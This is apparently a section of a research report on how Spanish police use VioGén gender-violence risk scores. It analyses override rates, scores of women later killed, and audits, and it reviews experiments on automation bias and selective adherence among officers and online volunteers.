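Recent figures for VioGén 2 do not show how often officers accept the score. Baena (2026), in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*, reports the ministry's counts for August 2026 by risk level, but no acceptance rate. AIthropology Lab's *Who bears the burden of proof* (2026) describes the officer's power to raise a level but gives no figure for how often officers use it. The acceptance rate from the old system is a poor substitute, because VioGén 2 removed the *no apreciado* level and officers can no longer make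 the smallest of the old overrides, from *no apreciado* to low. If that override was common, the acceptance rate would have risen with the reform even if officers behaved exactly as before.

### Why careful officers would also agree often

The 95% rate is not enough to show that officers "are delegating their agency onto the system", as Eticas concludes, though some may well be. An officer who always made up her mind before looking at the level would still usually agree with the formula, because she filled in the form herself and it covers most of what she would consider anyway.

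The levels are also broad enough to hide a good deal of disagreement. Eticas reproduces the cut-off points for VPR4.0 from López Ossorio's doctoral thesis of 2017. On that form, a case was low if it scored above 9.353 and up to 21.886, and medium from there up to 34.715. An officer who thought that a case with a score of 11 was really more like a 20 would have had no reason to change the level. (The thesis also confirms that VPR4.0 used a weighted sum, with double weight for most of the indicators linked to killings. Outsiders therefore know more about that version than the ministry's refusal to give Catanzaro the formula would suggest.)

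Acceptance rates also understate disagreement when officers can raise a risk level but not lower it. Suppose an officer disagrees with one level in ten, and thinks half of those are too low and half too high. She can change only the ones she thinks are too low, so her recorded acceptance rate is 95%, although she agreed with only 90% of the levels.

A level also counts as accepted if it changes because the officer corrected an answer. The Star reports that Luz, a woman from a village in southern Spain, knew some of the police and was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. Her level was low after repeated attacks, and rose to extreme only after she worked with a specialist lawyer. The officers who accepted "low" may have agreed with it, based on what she had told them. A better interview might have helped her more than officers more willing to override the score.

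Police make some of the most important decisions before there is a score to accept. One woman told Eticas that police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Officers in another city took the complaint, and VioGén rated her risk as high. An acceptance rate can include only the second visit, because the first produced no score. This is a single account, but a force could accept every score and still refuse some women's complaints.

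Risk levels also partly reflect how many women the police can protect. According to Eticas, López Ossorio's thesis set the cut-offs with three aims: to keep false negatives rare at the bottom of the scale, to put most serious cases above medium, and to size the groups in proportion to the resources available for protection. An officer who believes that a woman rated low is in real danger may therefore leave the level unchanged because there is nobody to send on patrol, without agreeing with the formula's estimate or deferring to it.

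Eticas goes further and claims that the system gives out only as many extreme scores as the police can afford, so that funding cuts directly reduce a woman's chances of protection. The thesis supports a weaker claim, that the researchers took police resources into account when they set the cut-offs. According to the ministry, the cut-offs do not change while the system is in use. The share of active cases rated medium or above also more than doubled between 2015 and 2021, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed quota.

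### How many errors a 5% override rate can correct

The Interior Ministry told the New York Times that about 14% of the women VioGén rated low, or one in seven, had reported new harm, compared with about 8% of those rated *no apreciado*, the level below. The score therefore sorts these women to some extent, but it still leaves many cases for a human reviewer to catch.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women with a low score, 140 will report new harm, and officers raise the risk level for 50 (5%). If the officers have perfect foresight, all 50 are among the 140, and the other 90 women who will report harm stay at low. If the officers choose at random, about 7 of the 50 (14%) are among the 140. Real officers would correctly pick between 7 and 50 of these women, unless their choices are worse than chance.

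More generally, let h be the share of low-scored women who suffer new harm and r the share whose level officers raise. As long as r is smaller than h, the largest share of the harmed women that officers can reach is

r / h = 0.05 / 0.14 ≈ 36%

while random choice reaches a share of r, or 5%. Better training could bring officers closer to 36%. They can only get past it by raising more levels.

The weakest assumption is that officers override low scores at the same rate as all the others. They might override mostly at the bottom of the scale, where an override matters most. In 2024, 83% of active cases were at the two lowest levels. If officers made every override there, and assessments were spread in the same way as cases, they would override about 6% of assessments at those levels and catch at most 60 of the 140. The true maximum could be somewhat higher, because cases at higher levels are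 reassessed more often, so the lowest levels make up less than 83% of assessments. It could also be lower, because some women never report the new harm.

Identifying more of these women would take many more overrides. Suppose the women officers pick are twice as likely as average to suffer new harm, 28% instead of 14%. To reach half of the 140, officers would have to raise 250 levels, five times as many as before, and 180 of the 250 women would have reported no new harm. On the counts for August 2026, raising a quarter of the low cases would add about 22,000 cases to the roughly 17,500 already at medium or above, so the police would have more than twice as many women to visit and patrol for. A national police union told the New York Times that some officers already have more than 100 victims each.

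Raising the level doesn't prevent an assault by itself, either. In the example, officers could move at most 50 women into better protection, and some of them would still be harmed again. When officers override the score this rarely, they can correct some exceptional cases but can't make up for a form or interview that misses one woman in seven.

### The women killed after an assessment

Partners and former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and the New York Times investigation, and 247 of the women had a VioGén score. The ministry would not disclose those scores, but the newspaper found scores for 98 of the women in reports that a judicial agency published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. Of these 98 women, 55 (56%) were scored at one of the two lowest risk levels.

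Some later articles give this as 55 of 247, or 22%. That counts the other 149 women as medium or above, though nobody outside the ministry knows their scores. If all 149 had been at the two lowest levels, the share would be 83%, so the share for all 247 could be anywhere between 22% and 83%. The 56% covers only the women whose scores are known.

At first sight, 56% seems a terrible result. But 83% of active cases were at little risk according to VioGén. If the score had nothing to do with who was later killed, about 81 of the 98 women should have been at those levels, and only 55 were. Relative to the number of active cases, women at medium or above appear among the dead almost four times as often:

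(43 / 17) / (55 / 83) ≈ 3.8

The score seems to separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones. But more than half of the women killed whose scores are known had been rated at one of the lowest levels, because so many women are at those levels that even a small risk to each adds up to many deaths.

However, the 83% is from 2024, while the killings go back more than a decade. The table shows how the shares have changed, using the yearly counts in the Eticas audit, The Star's figures for 2024 and Baena's for 2026. The lowest levels are *no apreciado* and low until 2024, and only low in 2026.

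| Date | Active cases | At the lowest levels | At medium or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 52,005 | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| 2018 | 58,498 | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| 2021 | 69,469 | 87.1% | 12.9% |
| 2024 | about 92,000 | 83% | 17% |
| August 2026 | 106,549 | 83.5% | 16.5% |

With 90% as a rough average for the years of the killings, the ratio rises from 3.8 to about 7, so the mismatch in dates makes the score look worse than it was. But Catanzaro cites a leaked document of the judiciary's governing council on 15 women killed in 2014 after they had reported their aggressor. Fourteen of them (93%) had a low or "non-specific" risk, almost the same as the share of all active cases at those levels in 2015, so in this group there is no sign that the score identified the women in most danger. Fifteen deaths are too few to conclude much, but the later forms may have been better than the earlier ones, and the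 98 cases include both.

Police protection also distorts the comparison, because women at higher levels whom the police save never appear among the dead, which makes the score look less accurate than it was. The 98 cases are not a random sample, since the newspaper could only use those for which the judicial reports gave a score. Even complete data on the killings would not settle whether officers deferred to the score, because the data would not show why they had left a level at low.

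### The ministry's replies

The ministry told the New York Times that homicide victims' risk scores do not give an accurate picture of VioGén, because some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment and in others the killer was a different partner. Both are fair objections to counting each of the 55 as an error. But the ministry has the dates and names, so it could exclude those cases and publish the other scores, which would be a better answer than withholding all 247.

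It also said that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, and the figures support this. By its own count, about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment. According to the developers' figures, which Eticas reproduces, the H-scale identifies 84% of the women who are later killed and wrongly flags 40% of the others. Out of 10,000 women, three of whom will be killed, it would flag about 4,000 to find two or three, which is too many for an officer to guard. Repeat violence is far more common, so the rarity of homicide does not excuse the system's failures to predict it. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised on VioGén from the start, told Catanzaro that repeat violence is the fairer test of the system.

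The ministry defends VioGén mainly by citing a fall in repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, and calls it an "incontestable fact" that the system has helped to reduce violence against women. VioGén may well have helped, but this comparison cannot show how much. The 2004 law on gender violence also changed many other things, and if more women now report at an earlier stage, the average case will be less serious. Eticas notes that researchers cannot measure the system's effect by leaving a group of women without it. Even if VioGén caused the whole fall, the figures would not show whether the formula, the officers or the patrols were responsible.

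### What Eticas could and could not measure

Eticas asked the ministry for information in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress intervened. It offered to audit the system confidentially and for free, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas also never received the data behind the formula. Most of the research on how well VioGén works comes from people who helped build it or work for the ministry or the police.

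So Eticas worked from outside, with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived violence. Using the judiciary's public record of killings, it found 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 in the areas VioGén covers who had previously reported violence. It counted the 71 without protection as "false negatives" and the 55 with a protection order as cases of insufficient protection. The New York Times' figure of 55 is a separate count, of women who had a low score.

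The record contains no scores, so Eticas assumes that a woman without an order had a low one. But judges grant orders to some women with low scores and refuse them to some with medium ones, as the cases of Lobna Hemid and Lina Guillén showed. The 71 cases are failures of the system as a whole, including the courts. Eticas acknowledges this when it describes its method, but in its findings it still says that women without children "were systematically assigned lower risk scores". It found only that 6 of 21 women without children had an order, against 48 of 100 with children. With so few women, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the gap is in judges' orders rather than in risk scores.

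The interviews are more useful. Eticas spoke to 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, and more than 80% of them described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it while in shock, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. Eticas recruited the women through a survivors' network and says they are not representative. Still, their accounts suggest that many of the problems arise before the officer has a risk level to accept or change.

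The full audit is a more reliable source for these figures than Eticas' web summary of the same work, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. The summary says that only 35% of the women were told their risk score, whereas the audit says that 35% were *not* told. The summary also dates the 71 deaths to 2003–2021, although the data cover 2009–2019.

### The counts for 2026

According to Baena, 89,016 of the 106,549 active cases on 31 August 2026 were at low risk, 16,355 at medium, 1,157 at high and 21 at extreme. Since October 2025, the number of low-risk cases had hardly changed, while the number of medium-risk cases had grown by about 11%. More overrides could explain this pattern, but so could more serious complaints or the new supervised period before closure, which takes some cases out of the active count. Totals by risk level cannot distinguish between these explanations.

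Baena also reports 14,046 cases marked "of special relevance", 80% of all cases at medium risk or above. Because so many of these cases carry the mark, a judge learns little from it about which woman is in most danger.

Most of the women killed in 2026 had no score at all. AIthropology Lab gives the Equality Ministry's count up to 23 November: 47 women killed by partners or former partners, 34 of whom, or 72%, had no previous report on record. No officer had a level to check in those cases. The proportion is much the same as in earlier years, about 73% in the Eticas data and 75% in the ministry's totals since 2007. Of the other 13 women, eight had a restraining order in force, which the man breached. A judge had already acted for those eight, and what failed was the enforcement of the order. (The count covers all of Spain, so some of the 13 may have lived in Catalonia or the Basque Country,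 where the police use their own tools.)

### Records that would separate deference from agreement

The ministry could learn much more from its own database. For each assessment, it would need the level the formula produced, the level the officer left in place, a code for the officer, the reason for the decision and what happened to the woman afterwards. The officer codes would show whether overrides are spread evenly or come from a few people. If two officers in the same station handle similar cases, and one raises 15% of levels while the other has raised none in three years, somebody should ask the second officer why.

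Officers' reasons matter most when they leave the risk level unchanged, because deference is hardest to detect in those cases. Eticas recommends that officers justify the level in writing both when they raise it and when they leave it. A note such as "neighbours interviewed, no earlier violence, he has moved to another city" is some evidence that the officer assessed the case. Busy officers might soon paste in the same sentence every time, but that repetition would suggest they were deferring to the score.

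Outcomes are harder to interpret. If women whose risk level officers raised suffer more new harm than women with the same score whose level was unchanged, the officers probably saw something the formula missed. If the two groups suffer the same amount, the officers may have chosen badly, or they may have chosen well and the extra protection worked. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by giving experienced assessors a sample of old files scored as low risk, with the scores removed, and asking what level each woman should have had. If the assessors rated 20% of the women above low and officers had raised only 5% on the same evidence, the officers were not acting on much of that evidence, whether because they deferred to the score or because they lacked patrols.

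Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, told the New York Times that people should say what they would decide before they see the machine's answer. If officers recorded their own risk level first and it matched VioGén's in 95% of cases, the high acceptance rate would mostly reflect agreement. If it matched in only 80% of cases and they still accepted VioGén's level in 95%, then in at least 15% of cases they had set aside their own first view, or had wanted a lower level and could not enter it.

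## Experiments on officers and others who are shown a score

Police files do not record what an officer would have decided without the score, but researchers can find out in an experiment. They can give two groups the same case and show the score to only one, or ask each person for an answer before and after seeing the score. Two research teams have run such experiments with serving police officers, and others have used paid volunteers online. None of the experiments below used VioGén or asked anyone to assess a victim's risk, so they are only indirect evidence about Spanish officers.

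### Dutch officers and escape routes

In May 2021 four local police departments in the Netherlands sent an online survey to about 400 street officers. *Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) analysed the answers of the 124 who completed at least one of its three scenarios: a burglary, an ATM robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario the officer had to choose which of two places on a map to go to in order to help close off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them.

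The researchers knew from interviews which place officers would normally prefer. After an ATM robbery, for instance, officers expect the offenders to escape by motorway in a fast car. The system recommended the preferred place to a randomly chosen group of officers and the other place to the rest. It also gave some officers a one-sentence reason, such as that robbers often flee by motorway.

Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 when the system recommended the place that officers tend to prefer, and between 4.7 and 5.0 when it recommended the other one. Selten and colleagues estimate that matching officers' own view raised trust by 0.38 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.62. Explanations raised trust by about 0.13 points, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.40, so the true effect could be zero.

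Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly trust AI and that confirmation bias, which this report calls selective adherence, is the greater danger. Their results support a milder version of that conclusion, because officers on average rated the advice above the midpoint of the scale even when it went against their professional judgement.

The evidence on whether officers followed the advice is weaker than the evidence on whether they trusted it. The main analysis relates officers' choices to their trust, and does not directly compare how often they followed welcome and unwelcome advice. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 1.28 times the odds of following the advice (e^0.243), and the interval only just excludes no effect. If unwelcome advice changed officers' choices only by lowering their trust, a drop of 0.38 points would cut the odds by about 9%, which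 would lower a following rate of 70% to 68%. The link between trust and choice may also not be causal, since an officer who already meant to drive to the motorway has a reason both to trust advice to go there and to act in line with it.

The study also had a group of officers who received no recommendation, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it was not relevant to their hypotheses. Without that group, readers cannot tell how many officers the advice influenced. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so advice that contradicted an officer's judgement was not necessarily wrong. The experiment can therefore show a preference for advice that matches an officer's own judgement, but it is a weak test of automation bias.

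### Rearrest predictions and the offender's race

*Can AI Help Reduce Human Bias?* (Lee, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to risk scoring. Police officers read profiles of young offenders and estimated the probability that each would be rearrested within three years. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. A longer account, *Racial Implications of Police-Algorithm Interactions* (Lee, 2025), reports that one group saw each offender's race, another did not, and a third saw it on only some profiles. Lee also varied whether officers learned how accurate the model was. *Algorithmic Accuracy by Group and Recidivism Prediction* (Lee, 2023) appears to be the registration of the same experiment and describes an online survey planned for February 2023.

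Officers gave Black offenders higher first estimates than White offenders with the same recorded characteristics, but only when they could see race. Officers who knew the offender's race tended to move their estimates towards the algorithm's after seeing it. But only Black officers lowered their estimates significantly, while White officers did not significantly change theirs.

Lee takes this as a sign that algorithms reduce bias only to a limited extent, which seems right. The reason the two groups of officers differed is less clear. White officers may have discounted advice that contradicted their own judgment, which would be selective adherence. They may also have started closer to the algorithm's estimate and had less to revise. Finding a significant change in one group but not in the other is also weaker evidence of a difference between them than a direct test would be.

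The effect of a score seems to depend on who reads it, which matters for a police force that hopes a score will even out its officers' prejudices. The gap in first estimates disappeared when officers could not see race, which suggests a remedy that does not involve the algorithm. The officer who interviews a woman will see her, but a second reviewer could work from a file without names, photographs or nationality.

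### Whether people notice that a tool is wrong

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In June 2018, each participant read short profiles of 25 real American defendants and estimated the chance that the person, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. The control group saw no score, while the other group saw the estimate of a risk tool that Green and Chen had built to resemble those in American courts.

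Participants who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the tool alone. The more confident they were, the less accurate their predictions tended to be, and their opinion of the tool's accuracy was unrelated to its actual accuracy. A score above their own estimate raised their predictions 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for White ones, and they were 36.4% more likely to predict a risk higher than the score when the defendant was Black.

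Green and Chen ran a larger experiment in March 2019, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In it, 1,156 participants judged pretrial release cases and 732 judged whether borrowers would repay a loan. The researchers compared six ways of organising the task. One group had no score, and a second simply saw it. For a third, the score was already filled in as the answer, though they could change it. A fourth made their own prediction before seeing the score, a fifth saw an explanation with it, and a sixth learned after each case what had really happened.

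To measure accuracy, let p be the predicted probability and let y be 1 if the bad outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Each prediction then earns

1 − (p − y)²

so that a prediction of 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant behaves and 0.51 if he does not. In the pretrial task, participants without a score averaged 0.750, those who simply saw it 0.774, and the tool 0.803. The score therefore closed a little under half of the gap between unaided people and the tool. Among participants who had to predict first, the average rose to 0.782, or about 60% of the gap. The loan task gave the same order, with 68% of the gap closed by simply showing the score and 82% by asking for a prediction first.

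Neither filling in the answer in advance nor providing explanations made a significant difference to accuracy compared with showing the score alone. Telling people the outcome of each case lowered their accuracy, to 0.751 in the pretrial task, which was no better than having no score. After seeing the first outcome, participants moved their predictions towards 0% and 100%, apparently because they thought a good forecaster should have known what would happen.

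In none of these conditions could participants judge how accurate the tool had been. Green and Chen also tested whether people leaned on the score more in the cases where it was better. They measured its influence as

I = (p − b) / (r − b)

where b is the prediction without the score, r the tool's estimate and p the prediction with it. Someone who would have said 30%, sees a score of 60% and answers 45% has an influence of 0.5. Influence rose with the quality of the score in only one condition, the loan task with explanations. In the pretrial task with explanations the relation ran the other way.

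This test is demanding. A well-founded estimate of 30% counts as poor if the defendant happens to be among the three in ten who are arrested or miss court, even though nobody could have known that from the profile. Except in the feedback condition, participants never learned the outcomes. The experiments therefore show that people who have only a thin profile and an estimate cannot tell a good estimate from a bad one, but not that people miss errors they could have detected. An officer who accepts a risk level after a hurried interview is in much the same position as the participants.

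The evidence on explanations is also limited. Selten and colleagues tested whether an explanation made officers trust advice more, and Green and Chen tested whether it made predictions more accurate. An officer might still need to know what drove a score to find a wrong entry on the form, but neither team planted such an entry to test this.

### From an estimate to a decision

Even with an accurate estimate of risk, a court deciding on pretrial detention also has to weigh the person's liberty, and a lender may want to support poorer applicants. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether seeing a score changes how people weigh risk against these other considerations. Its 2,140 online participants decided on either pretrial detention or government loans for home improvements.

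Green and Chen measured how likely participants were to detain a defendant at a given level of perceived risk, with and without a score. Comparing decisions alone would not have shown whether a score changes the weight people give to risk, because it may only change how risky they think a defendant is. Suppose two people both think that a defendant has a 40% chance of missing court or being arrested. If the one who has seen a score is more likely to detain him, the score has changed how much weight risk gets in the decision, apart from any effect on the estimate.

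In the detention task, seeing the score made participants respond more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, it made them more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. The scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but these changes in how they made decisions counteracted that benefit.

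The direction of this effect is not obvious in a police station, where caution means protecting a woman and officers often have to weigh that against the number of free patrols. If a score makes officers react more sharply to differences in risk, women at high levels might get more attention than before and women at low levels less. This is conjecture, but reduced attention to women at low levels would be a problem even if the score were accurate, because a woman at low risk of another assault may still have good reasons to need an escort to court.

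### Judging before or after the machine

Ujué Agudo essentially proposes that people make their own prediction before seeing the score. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, which scores inmates' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials using RisCanvi see the assessment first and then confirm or modify it.

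In the first experiment, 150 online participants from Spain judged three defendants. For each defendant, they read seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Participants could answer high, medium or low.

One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a final judgement with the rating no longer on screen. The other group gave its own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. Both groups had read the statements before seeing any rating, so they differed only in whether they had to give their own judgement first. The first group's situation is close to that of an officer using VioGén, who has heard the woman's account but has not had to name a risk level before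 the system shows one.

The table gives the results for the case where the AI was wrong. The "medium" figures were calculated by subtraction from the figures Agudo and colleagues report.

| Answer in the case where the AI was wrong | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI off the screen: correct | 49 (66%), before seeing the AI | 28 (37%), after seeing the AI |
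| Confirm or change, AI on the screen: correct | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| Confirm or change: medium | 32 (43%) | 35 (46%) |
| Confirm or change: the AI's wrong answer | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |

The most striking difference, 66% against 37%, is between people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong rating and people who had. This is good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but it cannot show that judging first protects anyone, because the people who judged first had not yet seen the advice. The same limitation applies to the two cases in which the AI was right, where 63% of those who had seen its rating got both cases right, against 35% of those who had not.

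Testing whether judging first helps means comparing the groups after both have seen the AI's wrong rating. At that point, 43% of those who judged first were correct, against 34% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). The groups' final answers were closer still, at 43% and 37%. Judging first did not stop people from deferring to the AI, since the number of correct answers in that group fell from 49 to 32 after they saw its rating.

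Most participants who gave a wrong answer chose "medium" rather than the AI's rating. Agudo and colleagues count only 25 of the 150 participants as complying with the AI, but well over half gave a different rating from the one the evidence supported. The Spanish police records would not show this kind of influence. If an officer thinks a woman is at high risk, sees a score of "low" and raises it to "medium", the database records an override, even though the score led the officer to choose a lower rating than they would have given on their own.

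A second, preregistered experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries, nine cases instead of three, a scale from 0 to 100 and clearer witness statements. Agudo and colleagues conclude from both experiments that wrong AI support reduces accuracy, particularly when people receive it before they judge. They also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people chose substitutes for ingredients in a meal. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better than those who saw it first, but it still influenced them.

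Together with Green and Chen's larger samples, this makes it fairly plausible that judging first has a modest benefit. Their participants' first predictions improved over the 40 cases in the pretrial task, probably because they learned from each score they saw. Predicting first was also associated with smaller racial differences in the tool's influence. When the tool's estimate was higher than people would have predicted unaided, its influence in the ordinary condition was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for White defendants, a gap of 0.38. The gap was 0.07 among participants who predicted first.

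Part of that fall may come from the way Green and Chen measured it. In the predict-first condition, b is the participant's own first answer, so the calculation leaves out any prejudice already in that answer. A separate measure, how far participants went above or below the score for each race, does not have this problem, and it also fell, from 2.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

For a police force, the stronger argument for recording officers' own ratings before showing them the score is that someone else can then read those ratings. If officers still move towards the score after recording a rating, asking for it first will not correct many errors. But a system that stores both ratings could send a case to a supervisor when the officer's is "high" and the formula's is "low", before the officer can move their rating towards the score.

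*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting, in which warning people about AI errors and biases made them less likely to adopt those biases. A similar warning could also be added to the VioGén screen quickly and at little cost, though an officer who sees the same sentence in every case may stop reading it.

### How far the volunteers resemble officers

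Agudo and colleagues justify using laypeople by citing Green and Chen (2021) for the view that laypeople and professionals do not behave differently. But Green and Chen argue only that their results could carry over to professionals, since judges and financial professionals are prone to many of the same biases as everyone else. They write that the results do not reflect how experts make real decisions, and that specialised knowledge and professional identity shape how practitioners respond to a score.

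Experience does not seem to solve these problems reliably. Green and Chen cite research in which longer careers in finance did not reduce the effect of being primed to think about risk, and research in which experts used algorithmic forecasts less well than laypeople did. But they also cite evidence that experts override some wrong predictions in practice. The Dutch officers were about 48 years old on average, so most had probably served for a long time, but the main analysis does not separate newer officers from longer-serving ones. Comparing the two groups would be valuable for VioGén, where the officer who takes the first report may have far less practice with the form than the specialist who does the reassessment.

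Volunteers and officers differ most in what they know. In the pretrial experiments, the profile contained the five facts that the tool used, plus race and gender, and in the loan task it contained exactly what the tool used. Volunteers had almost no basis for departing from the score, so it is unsurprising that those who followed the tool more often did better. An officer has heard the woman speak, and may also have recordings, a neighbour's account and the state of the flat to go on. The finding that people would do better to follow the score therefore should not be assumed to hold for officers without a separate test.

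Other results are more likely to carry over to policing. Officers rarely find out whether a low score was right, so they probably find it about as hard as the volunteers did to judge the tool's accuracy. The racial pattern in Green and Chen's experiments also resembles what Lee found among police, at least in the first estimates. But none of the percentages is a reliable forecast for a police station, because the volunteers answered for a few dollars and nobody's safety depended on their answers.

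### Why the experiments disagree

Agudo and colleagues found that people deferred to a machine that was wrong. The Dutch officers trusted advice that suited them, and White officers in Lee's experiment hardly changed their judgments. Agudo and colleagues also describe a study by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which participants predicted reoffending, saw a computer's prediction and changed their answer in only a minority of cases. The researchers set different tasks and looked for different mistakes, so these results are not necessarily contradictory. Ignoring a tool counts as a mistake when the tool is more accurate than unaided people, while following it counts as a mistake when the researchers have planted a wrong answer.

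The order of information probably explains part of the disagreement. In the experiments by Lee and by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, people gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, and they may have been reluctant to abandon what they had just written down. This explanation has some experimental support, but it is incomplete, because the participants in Agudo's experiment who judged first also deferred to the machine.

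Some errors are also easier to see than others. In Agudo's task, the wrong rating contradicted seven witness statements, and only one participant in six adopted it outright. In Green and Chen's tasks, nothing participants were shown contradicted a bad score. If people resist errors better when other evidence contradicts them, officers should be better at resisting a "low" rating that clashes with a recording than one based on an interview in which the woman left things out. Better interviews would then both improve the score and make its mistakes easier to see. Knowing a tool's record may matter too. Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues told participants that the program was right 68% of the time, and Agudo and colleagues suggest that this made them wary.

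Professional confidence may explain the Dutch result. Police know getaway routes well, whereas online volunteers have no practice in judging defendants. This is conjecture, since no experiment here gave the same task to both groups. Selten and colleagues add that automation bias mainly appears in fields with a long history of very reliable systems, and their officers were using a mock system for the first time. Officers who have worked with VioGén for years may have become used to accepting its scores.

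None of these researchers varied time pressure, so its effects are also a guess. Selten and colleagues point out that officers in the field often have to decide quickly and in small teams, which may change how they use advice. A rushed officer might rely on the score because checking it takes longer, or might just as plausibly ignore it and go with a first impression. In VioGén, the easiest option for a rushed officer is to leave the risk level unchanged.

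None of the experiments varied accountability, which may be the biggest difference between the laboratory and the police station. An officer who leaves a level at "low" can say she followed the system if the woman is later killed, but an officer who raises it has used up a patrol on her own authority and can't prove she was right if nothing happens. This would push officers to accept the system's level even if they didn't particularly trust the formula. Researchers could test this by telling half of a group of officers that they will have to justify to a superior every level they leave unchanged, and the other half that they will have to justify every change.

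## How frontline officers and their supervisors use scores at work

A sergeant with twenty years on patrol may have less experience with VioGén than a colleague three years out of the academy who has completed the form hundreds of times. Police experience can help an officer notice danger that the form misses. Experience with the tool can teach an officer where it goes wrong, but it can also make accepting its risk level a habit. Two psychologists who worked on VioGén have made a claim about each kind of experience, and there seems to be no published test of either claim.

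### Years in policing and years with the tool

Antonio Pueyo told the New York Times, in a report that The Star republished, that investigations before VioGén were "based on the experience of the policeman". He said that when a young officer with little experience meets a woman after an attack late at night, for example, VioGén could help the officer detect the risk of further violence.

This is plausible, because the form prompts beginners to ask whether the aggression or threats have escalated in the last six months and whether the woman has told the man that she wants to leave him. A beginner who thinks of domestic violence mainly as physical injury might not otherwise ask either question. But a paper checklist of the same items, with no formula behind it, would help just as much. It is unclear whether the risk level itself adds anything for beginners, who also have the least experience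 to draw on in challenging a level that is too low.

López Ossorio told Diss and Wilson that officers who have used the tool a lot "tend to trust the result of the tool". He added that it reduces bias from professionals' subjectivity, and that the aim is to use both the tool and the professional.

He seems to have meant this as a point in the tool's favour, and it may be. Police were sceptical when VioGén arrived, according to The Star, and may have come to trust it because its risk levels usually matched what they saw. But officers could come to trust the levels even if they were only moderately good. About 86% of the women VioGén rates as low risk do not report new harm, so an officer who accepts every "low" without checking will seldom hear of a mistake. Officers who stay with the tool for years may also be the ones who trusted it from the start, since sceptics can ask to move to another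 unit.

López Ossorio's group built VioGén's H-scale from a study of killings, so Gemma Galdon, the founder of Eticas, overstated the problem when she told Diss and Wilson that the system's engineers never had data on what happened to women after a score. But officers can't learn from such a study what happened to the particular women they assessed, so even after years of using VioGén they may not learn when to distrust the risk level.

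If both psychologists are right, beginners gain most from the tool but are least able to correct it, while officers experienced enough to correct it have learned to trust it. Testing this in Spain would be difficult because officers now gain experience of the job and of the tool together. An officer with less than 19 years' service has never worked without VioGén. Researchers could give the same files to two groups with equal service, one that has used VioGén for years and one that has just transferred from another area, such as traffic policing. If the newcomers raised more of the risk levels that were too low, the other group's habit of trusting the tool would be a likely reason, especially as the newcomers would know less about domestic violence.

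### Caseloads and training in Spain

Francisco Javier Curto, the Guardia Civil commander who oversees gender violence cases in the province of Seville, told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive every day and each needs an investigation. He does not have the staff or budget to protect every woman, so VioGén helps his teams set priorities. He calls it the best system in the world and also says it requires close oversight.

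Both opinions are reasonable. A commander uses the levels to compare cases, for instance to decide which of twenty women gets a patrol tonight, and a rough ranking is useful for that. But the officer at the desk has to decide whether the level is right for the one woman in front of her. A commander who reads the high-risk files first and runs out of time will not find the mistakes among the low-risk ones.

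A police union has complained that some officers have more than 100 victims each. With the national mix of risk levels in August 2026, 100 women would include about 84 at low risk, 15 at medium and one at high. Over 90 days, the rules would require 84 to 126 reassessments of the low-risk cases, depending on how many have court measures in force, plus 45 of the medium-risk cases and 13 of the high-risk one. That makes 142 to 184 reassessments, or two to three every working day, on top of visits and new complaints. Colleagues may share the work, but an officer with so many forms to complete has little time to make enquiries about each case, such as phoning a neighbour.

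José Iniesta, a civil guard in Alicante and a leader of the United Association of Civil Guards, told the New York Times that too few officers have the training to keep up with growing caseloads. He said police outside the big cities often have to choose between working on violence against women and working on other crimes. The Sindicato Unificado de Policía, which represents national police officers, said that even the most effective technology cannot make up for a lack of trained experts. Curto, who defends the system, describes much the same shortage, which makes the complaint more credible, since unions have an interest in asking for more staff. Neither the unions nor Curto said how many hours of training officers get or how long interviews last, so it is hard to say how much conditions differ between stations.

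The lack of specialists matters most at the first assessment, before a specialised officer takes over. Victims' groups want psychologists or other trained specialists to lead the questioning. Nessrin Bensaid, a lawyer who represents bereaved families, told Diss and Wilson that the system also needs more social workers, translators and interpreters, and that migrant women are especially at risk. Longer interviews would not be enough on their own, since Stefany González Escarramán was given the lowest risk level after a five-hour interview.

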